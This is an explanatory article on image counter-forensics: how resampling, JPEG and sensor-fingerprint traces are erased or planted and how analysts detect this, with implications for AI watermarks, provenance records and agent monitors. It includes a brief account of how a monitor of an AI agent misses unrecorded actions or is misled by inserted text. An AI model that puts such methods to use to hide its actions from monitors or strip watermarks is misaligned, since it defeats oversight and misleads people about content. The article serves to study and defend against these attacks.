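# Erased and planted detection signals: what image counter-forensics implies for AI watermarks, provenance records and monitors

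## What is a forensic trace, and how can it be faked in both directions?

Digital image forensics is the study of where an image file came from and what happened to it afterwards. Analysts rely on forensic traces, which are measurable patterns that cameras, editing programs and image generators unintentionally leave in a file. Counter-forensics, or anti-forensics, is the study of how to mislead this analysis. An attacker can erase a trace to hide part of an image's history, or plant one to suggest a false history. Attackers can also use both methods, at least in principle, against the signals that companies now deliberately put into AI-made content and against software that monitors the actions of AI agents.

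Two pictures that circulated in 2026 give an idea of who would want to do either. On 30 November an account on X posted what looked like a photograph of an American airport security officer in a face-covering veil, scanning a passenger. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows TSA Agent In Face-Covering Veil Scanning Passenger At Airport* (2026) reports two technical checks on it. OpenAI's public verification tool found a hidden watermark that marks the output of the company's image generator, and a classifier from the company Hive rated the picture 99.2% likely to be AI-generated. (A sign in the background also read "Welcome to United States of America", without the "the".)

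The other picture was a real photograph of a huge crowd in Tehran, which *The New York Times* published in March after Iran named a new supreme leader. An X account declared it AI-generated, but a photojournalist had taken it, according to *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Neither fact-check mentions anyone tampering with a signal. But a forger would have reason to remove the watermark from the airport picture so that people would believe it, and an opponent who wanted to discredit the Tehran photograph would have reason to add one.

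### The signals

Enlarging a photograph leaves an accidental trace. The program has to fill in new pixels, often by averaging their neighbours. In an example from Böhme and Kirchner (2016), a textbook chapter in *Media Forensics*, it puts a pixel of brightness 164 between one of 190 and one of 138. When someone doubles the size of an image this way, every other pixel becomes predictable from the ones beside it, and software can detect this repeating pattern even when the eye can't. Cameras leave traces too. Small manufacturing differences make some cells of a sensor respond to light slightly more strongly than others, which leaves a recurring pattern in the camera's pictures. Analysts call this pattern the sensor fingerprint, or PRNU (photo-response non-uniformity), and use it to link a photograph to a particular camera.

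A watermark, by contrast, is added deliberately. The watermark in the airport picture was SynthID, a Google technology that OpenAI also uses. It hides a signal in the image itself for a matching detector to recognise later.

A provenance record is a signed statement, attached to a file, of where the content came from and any edits made to it. In the main standard, C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, this statement is called a manifest. A camera might attach a manifest giving its model and the time of capture. If anyone then alters the statement or the picture, the cryptographic check fails. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, by the Microsoft researchers Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), points out that a valid signature establishes who vouched for the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but the statement may still be false.

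OpenAI gives its images both a manifest and a watermark, because the manifest holds more detail and the watermark is more likely to survive a screenshot. OpenAI warns on its verification page that the tool can find only supported OpenAI signals that are still in the file. Finding no signal therefore doesn't show that a picture came from a camera.

Hive's classifier is an unmarked-content detector, which uses an image's statistics to classify it as AI-made or not, without needing a watermark or manifest. Such detectors make false positives, where they report something absent (here, AI generation in a real photograph), and false negatives, where they fail to report something present. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) audited five leading tools for the company NewsGuard in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*. Together, the tools labeled authentic images AI-generated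 13.33% of the time, and the worst tool did so 40% of the time.

The last kind of signal concerns actions. An AI agent carries out tasks by issuing commands, and a monitor is a program, often another AI model, that reads the record of those commands and flags suspicious ones. Suppose an agent told to fix a bug copies a file of passwords. The monitor should flag this, but it will miss the theft if the copying isn't recorded. It may also flag a harmless agent if someone inserts suspicious-looking text into the record.

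### An attack in symbols

The clearest general account of all this predates the AI signals. Böhme and Kirchner (2012), in *Counter-Forensics*, begin with how an image comes about. A device acquires a scene N and turns it into a digital file; software may then process the file:

I = generate(N, θ) = process(acquire(N))

Here I is the finished image and θ stands for all the particulars, such as the camera, its settings and any later editing. The image is original if the processing step does nothing, and computer-generated if there was no acquisition step. Processing can also take several images as input, as when a forger pastes one photograph into another. The analyst sees only I and has to infer from it how the image was made.

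To do so she sets up classes of origin. For detecting manipulation there might be two: C₀ for images straight from the camera and C₁ for images with later processing. For identifying a camera there would be one class per device. The classes sort ways of making an image rather than images, because the same file could in principle come out of more than one of them. That ambiguity is why the analyst needs probabilities. She asks how probable this particular image would be under each class, and decides for C₁ if

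Pr(I | C₁) / Pr(I | C₀) > τ

This is a likelihood-ratio test. An image with the averaging pattern of enlargement has a high ratio because it is far more probable if someone resized it than if it came untouched from a camera. The analyst calls an image processed when its ratio exceeds the threshold τ. To make the fewest errors overall, she should pick whichever class is more probable given the image, which by Bayes' theorem means setting τ to Pr(C₀) / Pr(C₁). If originals outnumber processed images nine to one, the image must be more than nine times as probable under processing before she calls it processed. Raising τ further gives fewer false positives and more false negatives. She can also decline to decide when the two classes are too close in probability.

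An attack is then one more processing step that changes the verdict:

J = attack(I), such that decide(J) ≠ decide(I)

Böhme and Kirchner require I and J to be semantically equivalent, meaning that they represent the same scene equally well, within a tolerance that depends on the image quality. Otherwise an attacker could succeed by submitting a different picture. They also require that the attacker have a realistic chance of finding the change with the computing power available. In a typical forgery, the forger first changes what the picture shows, for example by enlarging a figure and pasting it into a crowd, which leaves traces. The attack itself comes second and must hide those traces while preserving the false meaning.

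In practice nobody knows these probabilities. There are far too many possible images to sample adequately, and good forgeries take manual work, so there are few to learn from. Real detectors therefore reduce an image to one or a few measurements, such as the strength of the repeating pattern, and apply a threshold. Most of the attacker's opportunity comes from this, because her forgery only has to resemble a genuine photograph in the respects that the detector measures. Böhme and Kirchner describe the contest as a competition for the best model of images, and they also derive a bound on what an analyst could detect with any model.

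### Robustness, security and the ways of attacking

A detector's robustness is its reliability under legitimate processing, such as when a newspaper shrinks a picture or a messaging service compresses it, and its security is its reliability against someone trying to mislead it. According to Böhme and Kirchner, most experimental papers of the time reported how performance fell as JPEG compression grew stronger. Those results are a fair guide to average performance, but an intelligent opponent will look for the worst case.

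A detector must be robust to be secure, because if ordinary compression defeats it, anyone can defeat it without knowing how it works. But robustness doesn't guarantee security, since a detector may survive every compression setting and still fail when someone who knows what it measures changes the image just enough to cross the threshold.

Compression works as an attack only when low image quality is plausible. A judge ruling on a traffic accident may accept compressed photographs that a driver emailed to the insurer. But if the driver claims to be handing over the raw camera files, signs of compression in them become evidence against him.

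A targeted attack exploits the weaknesses of one forensic algorithm, which the attacker usually knows. Böhme and Kirchner consider keeping the algorithm secret a poor defence, since evidence in court has to withstand independent experts, who would learn the technique. Another algorithm that measures something else may well detect the manipulation. A universal attack aims to preserve or repair so many statistical properties of the image that even tools the attacker has never seen would fail to detect the manipulation. This is much harder, and combining all the known targeted attacks doesn't achieve it, because each can disturb what another has repaired. In 2012 it was an open question whether anyone's model of images was good enough for a universal attack.

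Attacks also differ in when they happen. A post-processing attack removes traces from a finished image or adds them. An integrated attack changes how the image is made so that the trace never forms, for example through modified camera firmware or a resizing program that avoids regular averaging. An integrated attack requires more knowledge of the production process, but it leaves no incriminating intermediate version. With AI watermarks, a forger can likewise try to remove the mark from a finished picture or use a generator that never adds one. Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open-source models to come without watermarks.

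### Why "processed" does not mean "counterfeit"

In Böhme and Kirchner's definitions, every original photograph is authentic, and a processed version stays authentic as long as it is semantically equivalent to an authentic image. Once compressed for the web, the Tehran photograph is no longer an original but is still authentic. Which processing is legitimate depends on the setting. A website may expect compression, while a glossy magazine may refuse any loss of quality from its photographers but allow some colour correction. In a later chapter, Böhme and Kirchner argue that even a perfect technical detector could not settle whether an image is authentic in the sense that people care about, because the same operation can be honest in one context and deceptive in another.

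The definition can also fail in the opposite direction, by counting a forgery as authentic. Someone can print a forgery, or display it on a screen, and photograph it. The new file comes straight from a camera, so it counts as original and therefore authentic. Böhme and Kirchner acknowledge this as a blind spot of their theory.

An attacker can sometimes mislead people with a correct detection result. Young and colleagues describe a scenario in which an attacker puts a real photograph into an AI editing tool and makes a trivial change. The tool correctly records that AI modified part of the image. A crude checker then labels the picture as AI-generated or AI-modified, and viewers conclude that the event it shows never happened. A checker that displayed the original and the edited region would show them how little had changed.

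### Four cases

Combining the two moves with the two things a mark can indicate gives four cases.

| Case | Example | Who gains | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing a mark of fakery | Removing the watermark from a generated picture | A forger who wants it believed | False negative in a test for fakes: the fake slips through |
| Planting a mark of fakery | Adding an AI watermark to a news photograph | Someone whom the photograph embarrasses, or a rival of its publisher | False positive in a test for fakes: the real picture looks fake |
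| Planting a mark of authenticity | Adding a camera's sensor fingerprint, or a false record of capture, to a generated picture | A forger, or someone who wants to incriminate the camera's owner | False positive in a test for authenticity: the fake looks real |
| Erasing a mark of authenticity | Stripping the signed record from a real photograph | Someone who wants the photograph doubted | False negative in a test for authenticity: the real picture goes unconfirmed |

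Early work concentrated on the forger. MICC's *Counter-Forensics* (2015), a summary from an Italian research centre, lists three aims of attack: to hide tampering, to suppress an image's true origin and to forge a false one. Planting a mark of fakery is not listed separately, although it could count as forging an origin. The attacks in Böhme and Kirchner's survey likewise either remove traces of processing or add traces of authenticity. Their formal definition is broader than their examples because it covers any attack that changes the verdict, in either direction.

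The neglected case matters more now that people routinely dismiss real pictures as AI. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2018 for the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. Michigan Public (2024) applied the term to claims that a photograph of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally was fake. The forensics researcher Hany Farid ran the picture through two computer models and found no sign of AI or manipulation. People can deny a real event without a planted watermark, but one would give them a positive result from a respected detector to cite.

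A single attack may combine several of the cases. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" for attacks that make synthetic content appear authentic or authentic content appear synthetic. In their example of the first kind, the attacker strips the manifest and the watermark from a generated image, then signs a screen capture of it with a stolen certificate, claiming that a camera took it. Planting a false trace often depends on erasing the true one. Böhme and Kirchner observe that if a forger adds one camera's fingerprint to a photograph from another, a distorted version of the true fingerprint remains underneath, and a thorough analyst may notice that the image seems to match two cameras.

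Erasing a mark of authenticity is the easiest of the four to do by accident, because some social media sites remove metadata from every upload. People may also do it for an honest reason, such as a whistleblower who needs to remove a sensor fingerprint so that nobody can trace the photograph to her. For now the damage is limited, since most genuine pictures carry no signed record and a missing one proves little. Young and colleagues expect that to change as records spread, because people may come to distrust whatever lacks one, including footage of atrocities from witnesses who had no suitable camera.

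## How were traces of image manipulation erased, and were the attacks caught?

Most published attacks erase only the trace that a particular detector measures. Resizing is the easiest case to follow because simple arithmetic produces its trace.

### Resizing and rotation

When a program resizes or rotates a picture, it lays a new grid of pixels over the old one. Most new pixels fall between old ones, so the program fills them in by averaging nearby old pixels, giving more weight to the closer ones. If it enlarges a picture to 105% of its width, new pixel number n falls at position 20n/21 on the old grid. Pixel 21 lands on old pixel 20 and copies it, while pixel 10 lands at about 9.5 and is roughly the average of two old pixels. The grids line up again at pixel 42, and the sequence of weights repeats every 21 pixels. Averages are easier to predict from their neighbours than copies are, so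 predictability also rises and falls every 21 pixels. Rotation creates similar patterns because it also changes how the grids line up from place to place.

To find the repeating pattern that resizing leaves, forensic software predicts each pixel from its neighbours with a fixed formula and records the errors. A Fourier transform then splits the map of errors into repeating waves, which show up as peaks in a spectrum. In Böhme and Kirchner's example, the spectrum of an untouched grayscale photograph has only scattered small peaks, while enlarging the photograph to 105% adds a few that stand out clearly. Because the pattern recurs across the whole picture, the software can combine evidence from many repetitions, which reduces interference from the picture's content. A forger who wants to hide the resizing therefore has to break up the repetition.

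Kirchner and Böhme (2008), in *Hiding Traces of Resampling in Digital Images*, presented ways to do this. Their most elaborate method, the dual-path attack, treats coarse shapes and fine detail separately:

1. Run a median filter over the source picture. The filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it, which removes fine detail. Subtract the result from the source, so that only the fine detail remains.
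2. Resize the whole source picture in the ordinary way, and run an edge detector on the result.
3. Resize the fine detail separately, but shift each sampling position by a small random amount. Make the shifts smaller near sharp edges, where they would show as jitter.
4. Run a median filter over the ordinary resized picture from step 2, which destroys its periodic pattern, and add the disturbed fine detail back.

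In step 3, the program computes the new pixel at (x, y) from the fine detail around the old position

A⁻¹(x, y) + (n₁, n₂)

where A is the resizing or rotation, and n₁ and n₂ are random numbers from a normal distribution centred on zero. The edge detector controls the horizontal and vertical shifts independently. A horizontal edge would look ragged if the samples moved up and down, but they can move along it without visible harm, and that movement stops a periodic pattern from forming along the edge.

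The tests used up to 200 images, with the detector set to raise a false alarm on 1% of untouched ones. It detected ordinary rotation, enlargement and moderate shrinking very reliably, but found only 10–20% of the altered pictures after the dual-path attack. The attack reduced image quality modestly. Researchers usually express this loss as a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure on which higher numbers mean smaller differences. With 256 brightness levels, 40 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 2.5 levels per pixel, and 30 decibels to about 8. Hiding a rotation gave about 40 decibels, and hiding a change of size gave between 30 and 40, with the lowest values for shrinking. These figures compare the disguised picture with an ordinarily resized one, so they measure only the damage from the disguise.

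Böhme and Kirchner suspected that the attack left new traces. Researchers had already built detectors for median filtering, which the attack uses twice, but Böhme and Kirchner knew of no work on the traces of the attack as a whole. *Revealing Traces of Image Resampling and Resampling Antiforensics* (2017) later described a single detector for resized pictures, whether or not the resizing had been disguised. In both cases, interpolation changes the statistics of fine detail. The detector filters a picture in several directions to isolate that detail, models how neighbouring values depend on one another, and passes the results to a trained classifier. A forger could defeat the older detectors, which relied on regular repetition, by making the interpolation irregular, but the newer one uses evidence that remains after the repetition is gone.

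*Robust Resampling Detection in Digital Images* reports that simpler methods, resampling a picture several times and applying a variant of the median filter, also hide the traces well. The paper also presents an improved detector that is more robust to some of its attacks.

### The gaps that JPEG leaves

Rounding also leaves traces, and the simplest example is contrast adjustment. A program that raises the contrast assigns each brightness level a new value and rounds it to a whole number. Two or more old levels may end up at the same new value, while other values are left unused. A histogram, which counts the pixels at each level, then has spikes and gaps. A forger can smooth them out by adding a little random noise before the rounding. In an experiment that Böhme and Kirchner summarise, a detector caught every contrast-adjusted picture at a threshold that gave 10% false positives on 693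 natural images. With the noise added and a stricter threshold that gave 5% false positives, it caught none.

JPEG compression leaves similar gaps, but in numbers called DCT coefficients rather than in brightness levels. It splits a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, from a uniform patch to a fine chequerboard. Each coefficient is the amount of one pattern in the mixture, and DCT stands for the discrete cosine transform that computes it. To save space, the program divides each coefficient by a step size q and stores the result, rounded to the nearest whole number. Opening the file multiplies the stored number by q, so every coefficient comes back as a multiple of q. If q is 10, coefficients of 23.7 and 16 both come back as 20.

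In a picture that has never been compressed, the histogram for one pattern is usually a smooth hump around zero. After JPEG compression it resembles a comb, with values bunched near multiples of q and gaps between them. The values don't fall exactly on the multiples because the program also rounds the restored pixels to whole brightness levels. Saving the picture again in an uncompressed format doesn't remove the comb, so if someone presents the file as raw camera data, the comb shows that it was compressed earlier.

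Stamm and Liu (2011), in *Anti-Forensics of Digital Image Compression*, fill the gaps with noise. Stamm (2012), in *Digital Multimedia Forensics and Anti-Forensics*, gives the method in full. It assumes that the original coefficients for each pattern followed a Laplace distribution, a curve with a sharp peak at zero:

f(x) = (λ/2) · e^(−λ|x|)

The attacker estimates λ, which sets how steeply the curve falls, from the compressed coefficients. Each coefficient y then receives a random addition d between −q/2 and q/2, with probability density

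p(d | y) = f(y + d) / ∫ f(x) dx, where the integral runs from y − q/2 to y + q/2

With q = 10, the coefficients at 20 spread out between 15 and 25, somewhat more densely towards 15 because the curve falls with distance from zero. Under the model, the share of coefficients bunched at each multiple of q equals the integral of f over the interval around it, so the spread-out bunches together reproduce the whole curve f. A detector that looks only at the histogram then finds no trace of the bunching, provided that the Laplace curve fits and the estimate of λ is good. The damage is also limited, because the original and disguised coefficients lie in the same interval and so can't differ by more than q.

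Stamm compressed 1,338 grayscale images at JPEG qualities of 90, 70 and 50 and then added the noise. An established detector, which tries to recover the step sizes from the histograms, classified every image as never compressed. Böhme and Kirchner report that in an earlier test on 244 images, the detector still recognised 4% as compressed at quality 90, 7% at 70 and 18% at 50. The original publication gave no false-positive rate to compare these with. Stamm reports image quality for only one example, at 41.63 decibels.

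Compression also leaves small jumps in brightness where blocks meet, and noise in the coefficients doesn't remove them. Stamm smooths them with a median filter and then adds a little noise to the pixels. With this method at its strongest setting, a detector that had found 99.1% of ordinary block edges without a false alarm found them in at most 0.3% of pictures compressed at quality 30 or higher, but still found 49% at quality 10. Two existing smoothing methods, designed to make compressed pictures look better, left between 52.5% and 99.2% detectable, so a picture can look clean to a viewer and still be detected. In Stamm's own example, pictures at quality 30 and below had visible distortions, even though the detector missed nearly all those at quality 30.

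Most cameras save JPEG files, so a forger seldom needs to hide that a picture was compressed once. But editing such a file and saving it as a JPEG again creates two overlapping combs, which suggests editing. If the forger adds Stamm's noise between the two compressions, the second one leaves an ordinary single comb. The method in *Anti-forensics of double JPEG compression detection* (2012) instead hides the earlier compression by shrinking the decompressed picture and enlarging it again before the final save. This breaks up the old grid of blocks, but resampling detectors are designed to find such resizing.

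### How analysts found the added noise

Stamm's method restores the right number of coefficients at each value, but it can't restore the original coefficients. The replacements are random, which makes the picture noisier. Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro tested for this noise in *Countering JPEG anti-forensics* (2011) by compressing the suspect picture again at a series of quality levels and measuring how noisy each result was.

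Recompression exposes the attack because the added noise never moves a coefficient out of its interval. Compressing with the original step size therefore rounds the coefficient back to its value before the attack, which removes most of the noise. A much finer step would preserve the noise, so the level at which the noisiness changes indicates the quality of the hidden first compression. On a large set of images, the test recognised 97% of the forgeries and accurately estimated the original quality. In *Revealing the Traces of JPEG Compression Anti-Forensics*, Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro (2013) reported an average accuracy of 93% for a detector that works whatever step sizes the first compression used. The accuracy rose above 99% when they excluded almost lossless compression, where the steps are tiny and the attack has few gaps to fill.

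In *The cost of JPEG compression anti-forensics*, Valenzise, Tagliasacchi and Tubaro (2011) adjusted the added noise to do less visible harm to the image, but it then no longer hid the forgery completely. They concluded that such attacks are bound to leave characteristic traces.

Stamm's attack has another weakness. JPEG uses large steps for the finest patterns, and in some pictures it rounds every coefficient of such a pattern to zero. The attack then cannot estimate λ, so it leaves those coefficients unchanged. Stamm argues that the small errors from rounding pixels already give them a plausible spread, but analysts built a detector for this case. They also used calibration, a method borrowed from the search for hidden messages in images, to detect an improved attack that dealt with the missing estimates.

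Attackers also found ways to evade these detectors. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *A variational approach to JPEG anti-forensics*, smoothed the block edges more carefully and then adjusted the picture until it also passed the calibration-based detector. *JPEG anti-forensics with improved tradeoff between forensic undetectability and image quality* later described a method that defeats existing detectors of both JPEG compression and JPEG counter-forensics, with what it calls reasonable loss of quality. *Median Filtered Image Quality Enhancement and Anti-Forensics via Variational Deconvolution* presents a method that hides traces of median filtering from existing detectors while improving the picture, and its experiments extend the technique to resampling and JPEG block edges.

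These later attacks weaken the claim that a trace must always remain, or at least that an analyst can find it. "Undetectable" in this literature means undetectable by the tests available at the time. Analysts did well once an attack was public and they could study how it worked. The 97% and 93% results come from such cases, so they are weak evidence of how often an analyst would notice a method she had never seen.

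### Suppressing a sensor fingerprint

Hiding which camera took a picture is easier for someone who has the camera. The attacker takes a set of completely dark pictures and a set of evenly lit ones. Averaging the dark set gives D, the signal that the sensor produces without light. The evenly lit set, after subtracting D, gives F, the pattern of stronger and weaker cells. The attacker then cleans a photograph I by computing

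(I − D) / (αF)

where α keeps the average brightness unchanged. Böhme and Kirchner describe a test on a Canon S70 with 20 pictures in each set. Before the treatment, the camera's photographs clearly matched its fingerprint. Afterwards they matched it hardly more than photographs from unrelated devices did. The same formula run backwards can insert another camera's fingerprint.

The test used an early method of fingerprint matching, and when Böhme and Kirchner wrote, they knew of no version of the attack adapted to its successor. The loss of quality is hard to judge. The complete procedure, including the insertion of a second fingerprint, gave an average PSNR below 30 decibels. This exaggerates the harm, because PSNR falls with any change, even an improvement, and photographers use the cleaning step to improve pictures.

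### Attacks that don't depend on one detector

The attacks so far each targeted a specific detection method, so an analyst who runs several tools may still catch them. Böhme and Kirchner recommended combining measurements for this reason, but added that researchers still had to show how much harder this would make a forger's work.

Neural networks have since replaced many hand-designed detectors, but attackers still benefit from knowing which detector they face. An attacker with full access to a network can compute small changes to the picture that flip the network's decision. Tailanián, Gardella and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics*, note that one such attack worked very well against a known detector and far worse against an unknown one. Boato, De Natale and colleagues (2024) combine erasing with planting. Their attack hides the real alteration and makes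 the forensic tool mark other areas as forged, so an analyst may examine the wrong part of the picture.

A forger who doesn't know the detector can still use heavy JPEG compression. Compression programs based on neural networks seem to do more damage to the evidence. Berthet (2022), in *Deep Learning Methods and Advancements in Digital Image Forensics*, tested them against two kinds of tool that analyse compression traces, one for finding forgeries and one for recognising which social network a picture has passed through. They reduced the tools' performance more than other kinds of processing that degraded the picture equally. Berthet calls this an unintended attack, because a person could erase evidence just by saving a file in a new format.

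Tailanián and colleagues studied a more thorough method, which is to have an image generator redraw the picture. A diffusion model is a generator that has learned to remove noise from images in small steps. It normally starts from pure noise and ends with a new picture. For counter-forensics the forger starts with the finished forgery and adds only a limited amount of noise:

x_t = √(ᾱ_t) · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

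Here x₀ is the forgery, ε is random noise, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as the number of steps t grows. After 40 steps the noise covers the faint traces, but the shapes are still there. The model then removes the noise step by step. Because it learned from unmanipulated pictures, it tends to fill in fine detail of the kind that such pictures have, and the differences between the pasted area and its surroundings fade. More noise erases the traces better but lets the result drift further from the forger's picture. In a guided version of the method, a correction at every step pulls the image back towards the input. (Attackers also use regeneration to remove watermarks.)

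The experiment ran ten forensic tools on four collections of forged pictures, before and after the treatment. Each tool produces a map of where it suspects forgery. One way to score the map is to take the area that is both suspected and truly forged, and divide it by the area that is either. A perfect map scores 1. These are some of the scores for the unguided version:

| Collection | Forensic tool | Before | After regeneration |
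|---|---|---|---|
| Korus | TruFor | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Korus | Choi | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| FAU | TruFor | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| FAU | ZERO | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| COVERAGE | TruFor | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| COVERAGE | ManTraNet | 0.19 | 0.05 |

Many of the scores were low even before the attack, and on the fourth collection almost every tool did so badly that Tailanián and colleagues moved the results to a supplement. The attacks succeeded most clearly against ZERO, which went from finding much of the forged area in FAU to finding practically none. Only TruFor, which combines several kinds of clue, still worked acceptably after the attacks, and it too failed on FAU. This gives some support to the advice to combine measurements, but doing so is far from guaranteeing detection. On COVERAGE, an earlier neural network for erasing camera traces lowered the scores more than regeneration did.

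On the Korus pictures, regeneration without guidance gave a PSNR of 33 decibels, a typical error of nearly 6 brightness levels. An ordinary noise-removal program gave 43 decibels, or less than 2 levels, though it hid the forgeries less well and blurred fine textures. Tailanián and colleagues also used two automatic measures of how natural a picture looks, which need no original for comparison. On FAU and COVERAGE, the regenerated pictures scored better on both measures than the untreated forgeries, because the method had replaced real texture with convincing invented texture. An analyst who has only the regenerated file therefore can't rely on poor quality to tell that it was regenerated.

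The forensic tools in this experiment date from 2023 or earlier, and image generators have improved a great deal since then, so the scores are a poor guide to how the same test would turn out today. Tailanián and colleagues left open whether regeneration leaves its own traces. It might, because part of the fine detail now comes from an AI model, and a detector of AI-generated images could pick that up even if every tool for finding pasted areas misses the forgery. The method is not designed to reproduce a particular camera's fingerprint, so a forger who presents the result as an original from a known camera would have to explain why the fingerprint is missing or weak, or plant a new one.

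## How were false traces planted in images, and could planting be exposed?

To plant a camera's fingerprint, a forger first has to estimate it, and she can use the same method as an analyst. Suppose one cell of a sensor is 1% more sensitive than average. It records a brightness of about 202 where it should record 200, and 101 where it should record 100. In a single photograph, random noise and the details of the scene hide this deviation. But the deviation recurs in every photograph from the camera while the random noise changes, so averaging many photographs reveals it.

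The software runs a noise-removal filter on each photograph I and subtracts the result from the original. What remains is the noise residual W, which contains the fingerprint, other noise and some leftover detail. From N photographs, the usual estimate of the fingerprint at each pixel is

K̂ = Σ WᵢIᵢ / Σ Iᵢ²

For the oversensitive cell, K̂ should come out near 0.01. Bright photographs count for more because the deviation grows with brightness.

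To test whether a picture J came from the camera, the software correlates the picture's residual with J·K̂, the noise that the fingerprint would cause in that picture. A correlation of 1 means two patterns rise and fall together perfectly, while unrelated patterns score about 0. Real matches score far below 1 because most of the residual is other noise. In *Anti-Forensics of Camera Identification and the Triangle Test by Improved Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2017) compared 2,000 photographs from one Nikon camera with 2,000 from ten other cameras. A threshold of 0.0046 separated almost all of them, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

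### Copying a fingerprint

Gloe, Kirchner, Winkler and Böhme showed in 2007 that a forger could fool an early version of this test. According to Böhme and Kirchner, they made photographs from a Canon S70 look as if they came from a Canon S45. After cleaning out the S70's fingerprint, they reversed the cleaning formula to insert the S45's:

J = α · I_clean · F + D

F and D now describe the S45's sensor, and α has the same role as in the cleaning. The forged photographs then correlated strongly with the S45's fingerprint, as genuine S45 photographs did. The two sets of scores were distributed somewhat differently, but an analyst with only a couple of pictures would struggle to use that difference. Other researchers replicated the attack, including on phone cameras.

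Unless the forger completely removes the true camera's fingerprint, an analyst who has that camera, or other photographs from it, can still look for what remains. Goljan, Fridrich and Chen, in *Sensor Noise Camera Identification* (2010), assume a more careful forger, who uses a camera whose pictures have never appeared in public and destroys it afterwards. The analyst then has nothing to compare the remaining trace with, and the trace is too weak to detect on its own.

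### The triangle test

Goljan, Fridrich and Chen therefore looked for flaws in the planted fingerprint. In their scenario, Eve wants to frame Alice by making a picture appear to come from Alice's camera. Eve can't borrow the camera, so she estimates its fingerprint K̂ from N photographs that Alice has posted online. She then multiplies each pixel of her own picture by 1 + αK̂, where α now sets the strength of the fingerprint, and rounds the result. (The attack resembles one that researchers described in 2000 for copying watermarks between images.)

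Eve's estimate is an average of noise residuals, each of which includes random noise from the moment of exposure. Averaging weakens this noise but doesn't eliminate it, so the forgery contains a faint copy, at roughly 1/N strength, of the entire residual of each of the N photographs Eve stole. Two genuine photographs from Alice's camera share its fingerprint but not this noise, whereas a stolen photograph and the forgery share both and so correlate more strongly than the fingerprint alone can explain.

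To find the excess, Alice makes a clean estimate of her own fingerprint, K̂_A, from new pictures. She then takes a photograph I that Eve may have stolen and computes the three correlations between I, the forgery J′ and K̂_A, which form the sides of the triangle. If I and J′ have only the fingerprint in common, the correlation between their residuals should be about

corr(W_I, K̂_A) · corr(W_J′, K̂_A) · μ / q²

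The factor μ adjusts for overlap in the two pictures' content, and q, which is at most 1, is the quality of Alice's estimate. If each picture's correlation with the fingerprint is 0.1, and μ and q are 1, Alice should expect a correlation of 0.01 between the pictures. If she measures 0.02 instead, they may share something besides the fingerprint.

The formula is only approximate and the measurements fluctuate, so Alice has to calibrate the test on photographs that Eve can't have used. The experiment used 669 of these, taken over about four years. The threshold allowed false alarms on 0.1% of innocent photographs. Alice's own estimate didn't need to be especially good, since 15 evenly lit pictures worked as well as 100.

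The forgeries were six Flickr pictures taken with one model of Canon camera and planted with the fingerprint of another Canon. When Eve had used 20 stolen photographs, the test identified all 20 for every forgery. With 50, it identified between 60% and 100%, depending on the forgery, and with 100, between 20% and 76%. The test did worst on a picture that was more than a quarter overexposed sky. Fully saturated pixels all have the maximum value, so they can't carry a fingerprint.

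Using more photographs helps Eve because each contributes less noise. But Alice can prove her innocence without identifying every stolen photograph. In one example, she had 200 candidates, and Eve had used half of them. Testing them one at a time identified only about 48% of the stolen photographs, but when Alice pooled the results from 40 randomly chosen candidates, she detected the forgery about 99% of the time.

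This defence requires Alice to have at least some of the stolen photographs, although she needn't know which they are. She usually has them, because Eve has to get them from somewhere. She won't have them if Eve gets hold of the camera, takes her own pictures and deletes them before returning it. If Eve plants the same estimate in two or more pictures, the forgeries share the same leftover noise, so Alice can also run the triangle test on a pair of them without any stolen photographs. Detection rates for the six pictures ranged from 82% to 99% when Eve had estimated the fingerprint from 20 photographs, and from 40% to 85% when she had used 100.

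### How the forger can weaken the test

Roli, Cozzolino and colleagues (2014) proposed an algorithm to improve the attacker's chances against the triangle test. Li and colleagues later found that scattering the leftover noise is a simple way to do this. Eve divides her picture into blocks of 32 × 32 pixels. For each block, she picks 10 of the stolen photographs at random and estimates the fingerprint from those alone. If she has stolen 300, each one affects only about a thirtieth of the forgery.

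The experiments used 2,900 photographs from four cameras. Alice owned a Nikon D7000, and Eve planted its fingerprint in pictures from another D7000, a Canon and a Pentax. Eve set the strength so that each altered block had a PSNR of about 50 decibels, a typical error of less than one brightness level. At this setting, the ordinary fingerprint test accepted at least 97% of the forgeries. The table gives average detection rates for the forgeries made with the second D7000.

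| Photographs stolen | Stolen photographs identified, ordinary copying | Stolen photographs identified, scattered copying | Other forgeries identified, ordinary copying | Other forgeries identified, scattered copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| 100 | 92% | 54% | 100% | 63% |
| 300 | 67% | 7% | 100% | 25% |

Scattering hardly helps a forger with 20 photographs but helps one with 300 a great deal, so someone who posts hundreds of pictures is much easier to frame. The camera Eve uses also matters. With the Pentax and 300 stolen photographs, comparing forgeries with one another still identified 68% of them. Li and colleagues suggest that sensor noise or compression artefacts from a different camera model may give the forgeries something extra in common.

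Pooling also remained useful. The average detection rate was below 54% when Eve had stolen at least 200 photographs and these made up no more than 40% of Alice's candidates. It rose to up to 88% when Alice's candidates were exactly the photographs Eve had stolen, though Alice is unlikely to have exactly that set.

Eve can better evade the test for stolen photographs by planting a weaker fingerprint, but the forgery may then fail the ordinary fingerprint test. At 55 decibels, with more than 100 photographs stolen, testing candidates one at a time identified fewer than 4% of the stolen photographs, but the ordinary test accepted only 77–93% of the forgeries, depending on Eve's camera.

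Goljan, Fridrich and Chen concluded that planting a fingerprint without leaving a trace was much harder than people had thought. That still holds for a forger with few photographs to work from, but Li and colleagues' results make it doubtful for a forger with hundreds.

### Traces that look too authentic

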